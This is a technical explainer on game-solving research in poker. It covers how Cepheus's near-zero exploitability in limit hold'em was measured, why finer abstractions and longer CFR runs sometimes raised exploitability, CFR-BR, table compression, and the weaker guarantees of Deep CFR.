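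A mistake in the best-response program could have made Cepheus seem less exploitable than it is. Bowling and colleagues report that they tested the program on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies in the full game. One of those calculations came from a poker forum, where a user calculated in 2007 how much an opponent could win from a player who always raises. Johanson and colleagues got the same figure, 3,698 mbb/g, after converting the units.

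### The result and the dealer's advantage

The calculation gives a separate result for each seat. A best responder loses 87.7 mbb/g when Cepheus is the dealer and wins 89.7 mbb/g when the responder is the dealer. Cepheus's exploitability is the average of these two results, 1.0 mbb/g, or 0.986 before rounding.

The same two numbers give limits on the value of the game to the dealer. A dealer who plays like Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent, and an opponent who plays like Cepheus holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g on average. The lower limit is above zero, which proves that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed. The advantage is well over the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

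Playing against people could not have produced figures this precise. After the announcement, visitors to a website played 3,564,094 hands against Cepheus over about two years. Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/g, with a 95% margin of error of 5.2 mbb/g, which is five times the exploitability that the researchers wanted to detect. More hands would shrink that margin, but the visitors were not playing a best response, so their results are weak evidence about the worst case. To test Cepheus against stronger players, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 visitors who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g.

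### What "essentially solved" leaves out

Cepheus is still slightly exploitable, but one lifetime of play is too short to reveal this reliably. The 1 mbb/g threshold comes from the imaginary gambler who plays a best response for 70 years. Against Cepheus, that gambler would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over 61 million hands, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would have a 6% chance of finishing with a loss. If four such gamblers pooled their results, the chance of a combined loss would drop to about 0.1%.

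Tammelin and colleagues chose their scaling factor so that the program would reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within the available storage. The run ended soon after it reached that target, so the final figure of 0.986 isn't a limit of the method. Nobody has found an exact equilibrium, and these calculations leave the dealer's advantage uncertain by 2 mbb/g.

When Cepheus is the dealer, it almost never just calls as its first action (0.06% of the time), which agrees with the conventional wisdom among strong players. But Bowling and colleagues point out that different equilibria may play differently, so a player who departs from Cepheus's choices isn't necessarily making a mistake.

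The exploitability calculation covers every situation in the game, including those that no ordinary opponent would reach. Low average exploitability therefore rules out the kind of hidden flaw described in the first section, which an informed opponent could exploit for 100 mbb/g. The strategy could still make large mistakes in situations that even a best responder can rarely bring about.

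## Did more compute lower exploitability before the full game could be stored?

Cepheus's strategy came from a table that covered the whole game. Earlier limit hold'em programs could not store such a table, so their makers solved a smaller version of the game and used that solution to play the full game. Of all limit hold'em programs, these are the most like a neural network, which also has far fewer parameters than there are situations in the game it plays.

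More computation generally made poker programs less exploitable. The exploitability of the University of Alberta's competition programs fell from 298 mbb/g in 2007 to about 105 in 2011. But progress depended on how the researchers used the computation, and some uses made the strategies more exploitable.

### Grouping hands into buckets

Researchers call a simplified game of this kind an *abstraction*. In limit hold'em they usually left the betting unchanged and sorted the possible hands into *buckets*. The program then played every hand in a bucket the same way.

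Researchers often sorted hands by *expected hand strength*, the probability of beating a random hand at the end, averaged over the public cards still to come. This can group very different hands together. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a pair of sixes and the king and queen of spades, which have expected strengths of 0.633 and 0.634. The sixes usually finish near that average, while the king and queen finish either strong or weak depending on the public cards, so a good player would treat the two hands differently.

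One standard design had ten buckets in the first round and split each bucket into ten whenever new public cards appeared. This gave 57 million information sets, so each one stood for about 240,000 in the full game.

Designers expected finer abstractions to produce better strategies. Waugh (2009) notes in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* that several papers had stated this assumption and none had questioned it. The assumption seemed well supported, because the team that solved the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the annual computer poker competition every year.

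### When a finer abstraction is worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption in Leduc hold'em, a toy game with a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one public card appears before the second betting round. A player whose private card matches the public card wins; otherwise the higher private card wins.

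The abstractions differed in which private cards a player could tell apart in the first round. In the second round, the player learned only whether the public card matched their own. For each abstraction, Waugh and colleagues computed an equilibrium and then measured the first player's exploitability in the real game. The figures are in thousandths of the smaller bet per hand. (In limit hold'em that bet is one big blind, so the unit corresponds to mbb/g.)

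| What the player can tell apart in the first round | Opponent has the same abstraction | Opponent has no abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Jacks from other cards | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| Kings from other cards | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| All three ranks | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Everything (the real game) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The middle column contradicts the assumption. If both players can already recognise kings, letting them also tell jacks from queens raises exploitability from 272 to 360. An abstract game can have many equilibria, but the choice among them doesn't explain the increase, because even the least exploitable one in the finer game has an exploitability of 357.7.

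Allowing more bet sizes could also raise exploitability. In a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em, a strategy from an abstraction where players could bet only all their chips had an exploitability of 238. Adding a pot-sized bet to the abstraction raised this to 373.

Waugh and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand to explain the problem. One player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the amount the column player pays.

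| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the row player picks B. The row player then earns an average of 7 against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. In the full game, the average the row player can guarantee is highest when 8 − 3p = 6p, which gives p = 8/9 and an average of 5.33.

Suppose a designer simplifies the game by removing c and d. The row player can then guarantee 7 with any p of at least 5/8. In the full game, these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33, and one of them is optimal.

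The designer next puts c back, which makes the abstraction finer. The row player's best guarantee is now at 2 + 8p = 8 − 3p, so p = 6/11, and the strategy appears to be worth 6.36. In the full game, an opponent who plays d holds it to 6 × 6/11 = 3.27, which is worse than every equilibrium strategy of the coarser game. Restoring c made A more attractive, but d, the action that punishes A, was still missing from the abstraction.

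### Why refinement is safe against an unabstracted opponent

In the right-hand column of the Leduc table, exploitability falls with every refinement. Waugh and colleagues prove that this always happens when the opponent has no abstraction. If v is the value of the real game to player 1, and ε₁ is the exploitability of the strategy that player 1 gets by solving the abstract game, then

v − ε₁ = max over σ₁ in the abstraction of [ min over all σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ]

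The minimum covers every strategy the opponent could use in the real game, so it is the amount that σ₁ guarantees. Solving the abstract game makes this amount as large as the abstraction allows. A finer abstraction keeps all the old strategies and adds new ones, which can't reduce the maximum, so exploitability can't rise.

If the opponent also has an abstraction, the minimum leaves out some replies, so the solver maximises an overestimate of what each strategy guarantees. A new strategy may then look good only because the reply that beats it is missing. Suppose, in the matrix game, that the row player has only B and the column player has only c. The row player earns 5, which is also what B guarantees in the full game. If the designer adds A, the row player switches to it because it appears to earn 8, but it earns 0 against an opponent who plays d. With all four columns present, adding A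 would have raised the guarantee from 5 to 5.33.

An opponent's abstraction can affect a player's exploitability more than the player's own abstraction does. In Leduc hold'em, a player whose abstraction hid their own card in the first round had an exploitability of 219 when the opponent had no abstraction. A player with no abstraction had an exploitability of between 346 and 491 when the opponent used one of four abstractions.

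With an unabstracted opponent in limit hold'em, CFR would have needed an impractical 140 terabytes of memory for that player's table. Designers instead gave both players the same abstraction and enlarged it when they could.

### Larger abstractions of the real game

The fast best-response method of 2011 first made it possible to check whether these problems affected real poker programs. Johanson and colleagues used it to measure more than three dozen limit hold'em strategies. They tried four ways of grouping cards, each at several sizes, and larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable strategies. Two of the comparisons were strict refinements, in which the larger abstraction split existing buckets without moving any hands between them, and exploitability fell in both.

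More compute lowered exploitability, but the gains were small and diminishing. *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) gives exact exploitability figures for abstractions with 5, 8 and 12 buckets per round. The largest has 119 million information sets, 33 times as many as the smallest, but its strategy was only 9% less exploitable (289 mbb/g compared with 317).

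Their experiment also produced the first pathologies in the real game. They varied the player's abstraction and the opponent's separately and measured these exploitabilities, in mbb/g:

| Player's buckets | Opponent: 5 buckets | Opponent: 8 buckets | Opponent: 12 buckets | Opponent: no abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 | 283 | 234 | 122 |
| 8 | 380 | 313 | 256 | 101 |
| 12 | 436 | 379 | 289 | 87 |

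Refining the opponent's abstraction always made the player's strategy less exploitable, but refining only the player's own abstraction made it more exploitable unless the opponent had no abstraction. The likely reason is the same as in the matrix game. A player with a finer view of the cards learns to profit from distinctions that the abstracted opponent can't make, and a real opponent who can make them can exploit the resulting strategy.

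Refining both players together, as is usual, combines a helpful change with a harmful one. This may be why so much extra memory brought only a small improvement, from 317 to 289. It also means that no theorem guaranteed the steady progress from 2007 to 2011, which was observed in particular abstractions of poker.

### More iterations in a fixed abstraction

Researchers could also use extra computation to run the solver for longer without changing the abstraction. Longer runs brought exploitability almost to zero for Cepheus's complete table, but eventually raised it when the solver worked with an abstraction.

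Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, ran CFR on a 48-core computer in two abstractions with about 57 million information sets each. One was the standard design with ten buckets per round. Its strategy reached an exploitability of 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes, then slowly rose to 305. The other used *imperfect recall*, meaning the program didn't keep track of which bucket its hand had been in earlier. This left room for 9,000 buckets in each of the last three rounds. Exploitability there fell to 241 within an hour, then rose to 289.

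The strategies kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the abstract game throughout the run. Johanson and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2011, compared it to *overfitting* in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Early iterations corrected general mistakes, such as folding strong hands, which cost money against any opponent. Later ones presumably fitted the strategy more closely to an opponent that couldn't tell many hands apart.

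A second result from 2011 also suggests that an exact solution of the abstract game was the wrong target. The University of Alberta's Polaris program, which played against professionals in 2008, included some strategies computed with slightly altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One was computed with 7% added to a player's winnings from each hand. Its exploitability in the real game was 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for the ordinary solution of the same abstraction. Johanson and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the altered payoffs might mask some of the abstraction's errors.

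### Training against a best responder

If the opponent's abstraction causes the problem, the remedy is to train against an opponent that doesn't use one. Johanson and colleagues did this in 2012 with *CFR-BR*, in which the player being trained uses CFR within an abstraction and the opponent plays a best response in the real game. The method doesn't need to store regrets for the opponent, because it recalculates the best response from the player's current strategy each iteration.

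A complete best response would still have been too slow, since each one took 76 processor-days. In the version that Johanson and colleagues mainly used for limit hold'em, each update involves only a small part of the game:

1. The program randomly draws the public cards for the second and third betting rounds.
2. It calculates the opponent's best response for the last two betting rounds, given those cards.
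3. It updates the player's strategy against that response, then deletes the response.

In the first two rounds, the opponent plays a stored, unabstracted strategy that CFR improves. Those rounds are such a small part of the game that the opponent needs only about one gigabyte of memory, even with 48 processors working on different cards at once.

CFR-BR provably converges to the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction can represent, as long as the player doesn't forget earlier information. Both players have low regret, so their strategies approach an equilibrium. Because the opponent has no abstraction, the player's equilibrium strategy minimizes exploitability within the player's abstraction.

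Johanson and colleagues first tested CFR-BR on a game consisting of the first two rounds of limit hold'em, which was small enough to store a full table for the opponent. When both players used a five-bucket abstraction, the exploitability of CFR's strategy settled at 144 mbb/g. When the opponent used a full table instead, it settled at 81 mbb/g. CFR-BR also reached 81 mbb/g, without storing the opponent's full table.

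The improvement in the whole game was larger. In the ten-bucket abstraction, CFR had ended at an exploitability of 305 mbb/g, while CFR-BR reached 93. In the 9,000-bucket abstraction, CFR had ended at 289 and CFR-BR reached 61. The old programs had therefore been far more exploitable than they had to be for the size of their tables. Johanson and colleagues even produced a strategy with only 96,056 information sets that was less exploitable than any strategy CFR found in the abstractions with 57 million.

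After that, the curves flattened. At 93 mbb/g, further computation made very little difference because the player still had to treat hands in the same bucket alike. Only a different or larger abstraction could lower this limit. The figures below combine the results of Johanson and colleagues with those of Bard and colleagues for abstractions with the same number of buckets in each round.

| Buckets per round | Information sets | Exploitability with CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
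|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96,056 | 218 |
| 3 | 476,934 | 176 |
| 5 | 3.6 million | 122 |
| 8 | 24 million | 101 |
| 10 | 57 million | 93 |
| 12 | 119 million | 87 |

Over this range, multiplying the number of information sets by ten lowers exploitability by about a quarter. If that rate continued up to the size of the full game, exploitability would still be around 20 mbb/g. This extrapolation is rough, and it would be too pessimistic for better ways of grouping hands. But it suggests that the trend alone doesn't explain how Cepheus got below 1 mbb/g. Cepheus merged only hands that were exactly equivalent, so the merging didn't limit how low its exploitability could go.

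Better groupings of hands lowered exploitability considerably. In 2013, Johanson and colleagues compared twelve abstractions, each with about 57 million information sets. CFR-BR's exploitability ranged from 65 to 106 mbb/g, depending on how the abstraction grouped the hands. The best abstraction grouped hands by the whole range of strengths they might end up with, which separates the pair of sixes from the king and queen of spades. It also used imperfect recall to assign more of its buckets to the early rounds.

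### Match results hid the weaknesses

Before 2011, researchers judged limit hold'em programs mainly by how they did against each other. Bowling and colleagues later had each of the old programs play two million hands against Cepheus. To reduce the effect of luck, they dealt every set of cards twice and swapped the players' seats the second time.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
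|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

These figures come from the 2017 version of the Cepheus paper. The 2012 paper on CFR-BR gives slightly different values of 104.4 for Hyperborean 2011 and 41.2 for the CFR-BR strategy in the same abstraction, which has 5.8 billion information sets. CFR-BR's figure may be lower in the 2017 paper because of a longer run.

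Cepheus, an essentially perfect opponent, won at most 27 mbb/g from any of these programs, while a best responder could have won several hundred from most of them. Cepheus profits from opponents' mistakes that come up in its normal play but doesn't adapt to exploit others. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, more than any loss in the table, so a match of that length wouldn't have shown the losses to Cepheus reliably.

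Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors, although its exploitability was nearly twice that of Polaris 2008. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to *strategy grafting*. Waugh, Bard and Bowling designed grafting to build a larger strategy than they could compute in one piece (*Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games*, 2009).

Grafting starts with an ordinary strategy for a moderately sized abstraction. The designers divide the player's decisions into parts and solve a separate game for each part, in which the player must follow the original strategy outside that part. Each part can then have a much finer abstraction than the original. The designers then join the solved parts.

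Waugh and colleagues prove that a grafted strategy does at least about as well as the original strategy against an opponent who keeps playing a best response to the original. The proof does not cover an opponent who adapts to the new strategy. In Leduc hold'em, grafting improved one strategy's average result against a field of other programs from a loss of 7 thousandths of a bet per hand to a gain of 20. It also raised the strategy's exploitability from 247 to 509, slightly above that of a player who always folds.

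The limit hold'em version took 640 processors almost six days to compute. It beat its original strategy by 14.5 mbb/g and also beat a program with the largest single abstraction solved by then. In the 2009 computer poker competition, it finished second in one event and fourth in another. The extra computation had worked by every test available at the time, but no one had a method that could calculate the program's exploitability until two years later.

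Match results and exploitability also diverged for programs other than Hyperborean 2009, which had an unusual design. Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/g. The 2010 Hyperborean was less than half as exploitable but lost to Rockhopper by 3 mbb/g, give or take 2. PULPO had an exploitability of 399 mbb/g and won the event that rewarded total winnings.

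Lower exploitability can make match results worse. CFR-BR strategies were less than a third as exploitable as the CFR strategies from the same abstractions, but lost to them by between 17 and 26 mbb/g. Among the twelve strategies of Bard and colleagues, the one with the best average result was the most exploitable, at 436 mbb/g. The least exploitable, at 87 mbb/g, narrowly lost to one with an exploitability of 317 mbb/g. When a player has a limited set of buckets, guarding against attacks that ordinary opponents never make worsens its results against those opponents.

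Waugh suggests that larger abstractions nevertheless kept winning tournaments because their programs played fewer *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against some, as when a player folds an unbeatable hand in the last round. If an abstraction puts that hand in a bucket with weaker ones, the program may sometimes fold it. Finer buckets make this less likely, and avoiding such mistakes helps even against opponents who aren't looking for weaknesses. Waugh found that a measure of these mistakes predicted tournament results in Leduc hold'em better than exploitability did.

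Davis (2015) likewise concludes that exploitability alone doesn't fully measure a strategy's strength, and proposes tests against opponents who adapt but have limited ability to exploit it. Someone choosing a program to enter in a tournament therefore has good reason to look at other measures, but doing well on them doesn't make a program safer against an opponent who finds its weaknesses.

### How similar are buckets to a neural network?

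Abstractions and neural networks both must use one set of numbers for many situations, and both learn by self-play, usually against an opponent with the same limitations. The overfitting in limit hold'em came from this combination, so it could also affect a network that trains only against copies of itself.

The main difference is that the designers fixed the buckets before running CFR, grouping hands by general measures of strength. If two hands in a bucket turned out to need different treatment, training could not separate them. A network learns its own grouping. When treating two hands alike causes large errors in training, the network can adjust its parameters to tell them apart, and it can treat them similarly in one situation and differently in another.

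We therefore can't assume that the floors of 93 and 61 mbb/g apply to a network with a similar number of parameters. A network might do much better, since even the choice between hand-made groupings changed the floor from 106 to 65. It might also do worse, because training may not find the best strategy the network can represent.

A learned grouping still depends on the opponent used in training. The network learns to make the distinctions that matter in its training games, so if its opponent never uses a particular attack, the network is unlikely to learn to recognise the situations where that attack would work. Abstractions had the same weakness, and CFR-BR greatly reduced it by calculating what a perfect opponent would do in the real game. This was feasible in limit hold'em because each update needed a best response for only the last two betting rounds. In a much larger game, the program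 would have to approximate the perfect opponent, and the approximation might miss some attacks too.

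## Which features of limit hold'em made an exact table possible?

The betting rules mattered most because only 6,378 sequences of bets in limit hold'em lead to a decision, while the no-limit games that researchers play have between 10^37 and 10^151. Treating suits as interchangeable and compressing the table then made it more than 500 times smaller, which was small enough for a university cluster to handle in 2014.

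### Fixed bets and capped raises

In the first betting round, eight sequences of actions lead to a decision and seven end the round without a fold. In each later round, ten sequences lead to a decision and nine end the round without a fold. The players always have enough chips for every permitted raise, so their options in one round don't depend on the betting in earlier rounds. As Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, explains, this makes the total easy to calculate:

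8 + 7 × 10 + 7 × 9 × 10 + 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 6,378

The cards don't affect which bets are legal, so the number of information sets in each round is the number of betting sequences multiplied by the number of card combinations one player can see.

| Round | Betting sequences | Card combinations | Combinations with equivalent suits merged | Information sets after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1,326 | 169 | 1,352 |
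| Second | 70 | 2.6 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^6 | 9.0 × 10^7 |
| Third | 630 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 5.5 × 10^7 | 3.5 × 10^10 |
| Fourth | 5,670 | 5.6 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 1.38 × 10^13 |

More than 99% of the information sets are in the last round.

### Interchangeable suits

No suit outranks another in hold'em. A pair of aces can come in six combinations of suits, an ace and king of the same suit in four, and an ace and king of different suits in twelve. Before any public cards appear, the combinations within each group are strategically identical, so 1,326 starting hands become 169. By the last round, most combinations of cards have 24 equivalent versions, one for each way of relabelling the four suits. Merging equivalent combinations reduces the whole game from 3.19 × 10^14 information sets to 1.38 × 10^13, a factor of 23.

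This merging doesn't make the best available strategy any worse. If an equilibrium strategy plays equivalent hands differently, averaging it over all 24 relabellings of the suits gives another equilibrium strategy that plays them alike. The smaller table can therefore still represent an exact equilibrium, whereas a table built with the previous section's lossy buckets might not.

However, merging hands that differ only by a relabelling of the four suits can never shrink a game by more than a factor of 24, however many betting sequences it has. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such lossless merging as compressing too little to scale to large poker games.

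### Compressing the table

Even with the suits merged, the table has 3.59 × 10^13 actions. Each action needs four bytes for its regret and four for its entry in the average strategy, so the table takes up 262 terabytes (counting a terabyte as 2^40 bytes).

Similar hands tend to have similar regrets when the bets and public cards are the same, and Tammelin and colleagues used this to compress the numbers. They sorted the private hands by their average chance of winning, and the public cards by how many suits could still make a flush, then by rank. The program predicted each number from earlier ones and stored only the error. For example, if five neighbouring hands have regrets of 412, 415, 415, 419 and 420, and the program predicts that each will equal the one before, it stores 412 followed by 3, 0, 4 and 1, which take up less space.

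CFR+ works well with compressed data because it updates the entire game in every iteration. The program can unpack a block, update all of it and pack it again. A solver that sampled random parts of the game would often have to unpack a whole block to change a few numbers. Cepheus's program reused the space occupied by old data once it had read them, so it never needed room for two full copies of the data. Bowling and colleagues estimate that working from disk added only about 5% to the running time.

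The compressed table took up 10.9 terabytes, or less than one byte per information set. Compression shrank the regrets about twelvefold, from 131 terabytes. The rest of the drop from 262 terabytes came from leaving out the average strategy, which Cepheus didn't use.

### Rounding and exploitability

Part of that saving came from scaling the regrets and storing them as whole numbers. A scaling factor of 0.25 turns every regret below 4 into zero, while a factor of 64 lets the program distinguish regrets that differ by 1/64.

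In their Rhode Island hold'em tests, Tammelin and colleagues used factors from 0.25 to 64. Exploitability fell equally fast with all of them for the first 100 iterations. After that, the runs with the smallest factors fell behind, so four of the eleven missed the target of 1 mbb/g. This is probably because early strategies contain large mistakes, which even coarse numbers can correct, while later corrections are smaller than the rounding error.

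Coarser rounding didn't always save space. The best factor was small but not the smallest, because a run with a very small factor could need so many extra iterations to reach 1 mbb/g that its accumulated regrets grew larger and took up more space.

Rounding, like bucketing, limits how low exploitability can go, but lowering that limit takes much less memory with rounding. Doubling the scaling factor halves the rounding error and adds about one bit to each number. By comparison, using ten times as many information sets with the buckets in the previous section lowered exploitability by only about a quarter.

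Johanson calculated that standard CFR with eight-byte numbers would need 523 terabytes of memory. He considered this intractable on conventional hardware but thought better hardware might eventually make it possible. Less than two years later, his own group announced the solution, which they had reached mostly by reducing the storage needed.

### How much larger are other games?

Without merged suits or compression, the table for limit hold'em would have taken up about 6,000 terabytes. That was far too much for the cluster that solved the game, but a large data centre could store it. Freely chosen bets make a much bigger difference. Johanson counted the information sets in three no-limit games from the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

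| Game | Betting sequences | Information sets after merging suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 6,378 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| No-limit, $2 big blind, $400 per player | 2.5 × 10^37 | 6.0 × 10^46 |
| No-limit, $2 big blind, $1,000 per player | 1.3 × 10^62 | 3.1 × 10^71 |
| No-limit, $100 big blind, $20,000 per player | 1.1 × 10^151 | 2.8 × 10^160 |

The cards multiply the number of betting sequences by roughly two billion in every row, so nearly all of the difference in size between the games comes from the betting. In the last game, which has around 10^160 decision points, players start with 200 big blinds, the same as in the $400 game. It is so much larger because players can adjust a bet in steps of a hundredth of a big blind instead of half a big blind.

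A no-limit game can still fit in a table if it is small enough. Johanson proposed one for research, with 20 cards, two betting rounds and ten big blinds per player. CFR could solve it with 7 gigabytes of memory.

Go has approximately 10^170 decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports over 10^33 possible piece configurations in Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. A complete table for Stratego would need about that many entries for the opening move alone.

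Hold'em also has unusually little hidden information. The program that computed exact best responses had to track the probabilities of at most 1,326 possible hands, while a similar program for Stratego would have to start with about 10^33 possibilities.

At one byte per information set, the largest no-limit table would need 2.8 × 10^160 bytes. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store more than 10^80 bytes. Better compression can't close that gap, since even at one bit per thousand information sets the table would need more than 10^156 bytes. At one byte per information set, even the $400 game would need 6 × 10^46 bytes, about one for every two thousand atoms in the Earth.

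### What faster processors change

Graphics processors (GPUs) can perform many simple calculations at once. Because the structure of a game never changes between iterations, *GPU-CFR* works out the full sequence of operations once, records it, and replays it on the GPU in every iteration. On eight games, it ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same model of GPU. Most of the gain came from reorganising the computation. Even on eight CPU threads with no GPU, the new program was 2 to 51 times faster than the older one on its GPU.

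An 80-fold speed-up would have cut Cepheus's 68.5-day run to less than a day. This is only an illustration, because the speed-up was measured against another GPU program, on eight games with at most 275,983 information sets each.

The speed-up doesn't reduce the memory needed. *GPU-CFR* uses about 570 bytes for each state in the game tree, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 140 million states, while limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10^17. A program written for poker could use memory much more efficiently. But even with unlimited memory, a solver that is 80 times faster can handle a game only about 80 times larger in the same time. The largest no-limit game in the table is 10^147 times larger than limit hold'em.

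Faster iterations are more useful when a program has to solve many small games, as some poker programs do during play.

### Earlier predictions were too pessimistic

In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that researchers were nowhere close to solving full-scale poker and would probably never do so. Bowling and colleagues recalled this prediction when they announced their solution. The prediction was well informed, since Koller had helped develop the linear-programming method later used to solve Rhode Island hold'em.

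Limit hold'em, solved in 2014, is 3.5 million times larger than Rhode Island hold'em, which was the largest solved poker game in 2005. A doubling of computer capacity every two years would account for a factor of only about 20. Larger clusters also helped, but better algorithms were decisive. Switching from linear programming to CFR removed the need for memory proportional to the square of the number of information sets, and for limit hold'em that square is about 2 × 10^26.

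A table-based method can't repeat that improvement, because it needs some storage for every information set. If the largest solvable game kept growing at the rate of 2005 to 2014, it would reach 10^160 information sets in about 200 years, but after about 90 years its table would need more bytes than the observable universe has atoms. Koller and Pfeffer's mistake is a good reason not to assume that no-limit hold'em will remain unsolved, though any solution will have to avoid storing the whole table.

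### Solving a game without visiting every position

Researchers have solved some games without hidden information without examining every position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers this way in 2007. Takizawa did the same for Othello in *Othello is Solved* (2023), with a search that visited 1.5 × 10^18 of the game's approximately 10^28 positions, or roughly one in seven billion.

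To prove that a player can secure a draw, a program needs to find only one good move each time that player acts, although it must consider every reply. Othello has about ten legal moves per turn and lasts about 58 turns, which gives about 10^58 possible games. Considering one move on each of one player's turns reduces this to about 10^29. The program needs such a proof for both players, but it can save more work when different move sequences reach the same position.

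Takizawa first listed nearly three million positions that can arise after ten moves. He selected 2,587 that would together prove the game is a draw if his program had predicted their values correctly. Confirming those predictions required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Much of the work went into positions where the program already estimated that one player was far ahead, because those estimates still had to be proved. Some of these positions took unusually long to solve. Takizawa suggests that the program's estimates may contain large systematic errors, especially in positions that rarely arise in real games.

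Bowling and colleagues point out that these techniques don't work with hidden information. Positions in poker have no fixed value of their own, so a program can't solve one branch without considering the others. Even if a similar saving could reduce 10^160 to its square root, the table would still need 10^80 entries, about one for every atom in the observable universe.

Othello, which Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* calls the largest game ever solved, is much larger than limit hold'em. But limit hold'em still appears to be the largest solved game with hidden information that people play competitively. In its survey of earlier work, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes limit hold'em as solved, but lists no-limit hold'em and Stratego only as games in which programs have beaten top players. Zhang and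 Sandholm (2026) report a superhuman program, but not a solution, for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

### Could a strategy be much shorter than its table?

A good strategy can need much less information than a full table of its moves contains. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. A short rule based on the heap sizes written in binary gives a winning move whenever one exists, however large the heaps are. A table of this strategy would need a separate entry for every position. Takizawa's Othello player, a less extreme example, looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then calculates the remaining moves by search.

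Poker strategies also contain a lot of repetition. The regrets for limit hold'em compressed well because neighbouring hands had similar values. In the largest no-limit game, where each player starts with $20,000, Johanson sees little benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. If players can only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, no-limit hold'em has 4.42 × 10^13 information sets, according to Timbers and colleagues. That is between the counts for limit hold'em with and without merged suits. The figure of 10^160 is therefore far larger than the number of meaningfully different decisions a player has to learn. But an opponent can still bet $99, and a strategy built for the smaller game may respond badly to bets it leaves out.

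A compact strategy can be strong without storing a complete table. Sokota and colleagues trained a Stratego program with neural networks for a few thousand dollars, and it beat the most successful human player in the game's history with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. But that result doesn't show how much a best response would win against the program.

Nobody knows how short a nearly unexploitable strategy for no-limit hold'em could be. Even if someone found a short one, they couldn't certify it the way Bowling and colleagues certified Cepheus, because an exact best-response calculation has to cover the whole game. They would need a mathematical proof, as in Nim, or some other way to bound how much an opponent could win.

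## What guarantees remain when a neural network replaces the table?

Self-play with a neural network also has convergence theorems, but they are weaker. When CFR uses a table, the exploitability of its average strategy tends to zero as the program keeps running. If a network replaces the table, exploitability is only guaranteed to fall to a level set by how accurately the network predicts regrets, and more iterations alone don't lower that level.

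### How Deep CFR works

Deep CFR imitates CFR without storing a table or sweeping through the whole game. As *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* describes it, each iteration updates the two players in turn. For each player, the program does the following:

1. It plays through part of the game many times (10,000 in the main experiments). It tries every action at the decisions of the player it is updating. At the opponent's decisions it draws one action from the opponent's current strategy, and it deals the cards at random.
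2. At each of the player's information sets along the way, it calculates how much better or worse each action did than the player's current mixture. It stores these sampled regrets in a buffer with room for 40 million information sets. Once the buffer is full, the program discards samples at random, so that early and late ones have the same chance of surviving.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict the stored regrets from the cards and bets, minimising the mean squared error.
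4. When the player next has to act, the program applies regret matching to the network's predictions.

After the last iteration, the program trains one more network to reproduce the average of all the strategies it used, with a second buffer of stored action probabilities as the training data.

A network's predictions can replace table entries because regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average of the sampled regrets. If two actions have total regrets of 300 and 100 after 100 samples, their averages are 3 and 1. Regret matching chooses the actions 75% and 25% of the time whether it uses the totals or the averages.

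### The two error terms

The theorem for Deep CFR limits a player's average regret after T iterations. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it is no more than

(1 + √2/√(ρK)) Δ |I| √|A| / √T + 4 |I| √(|A| Δ ε)

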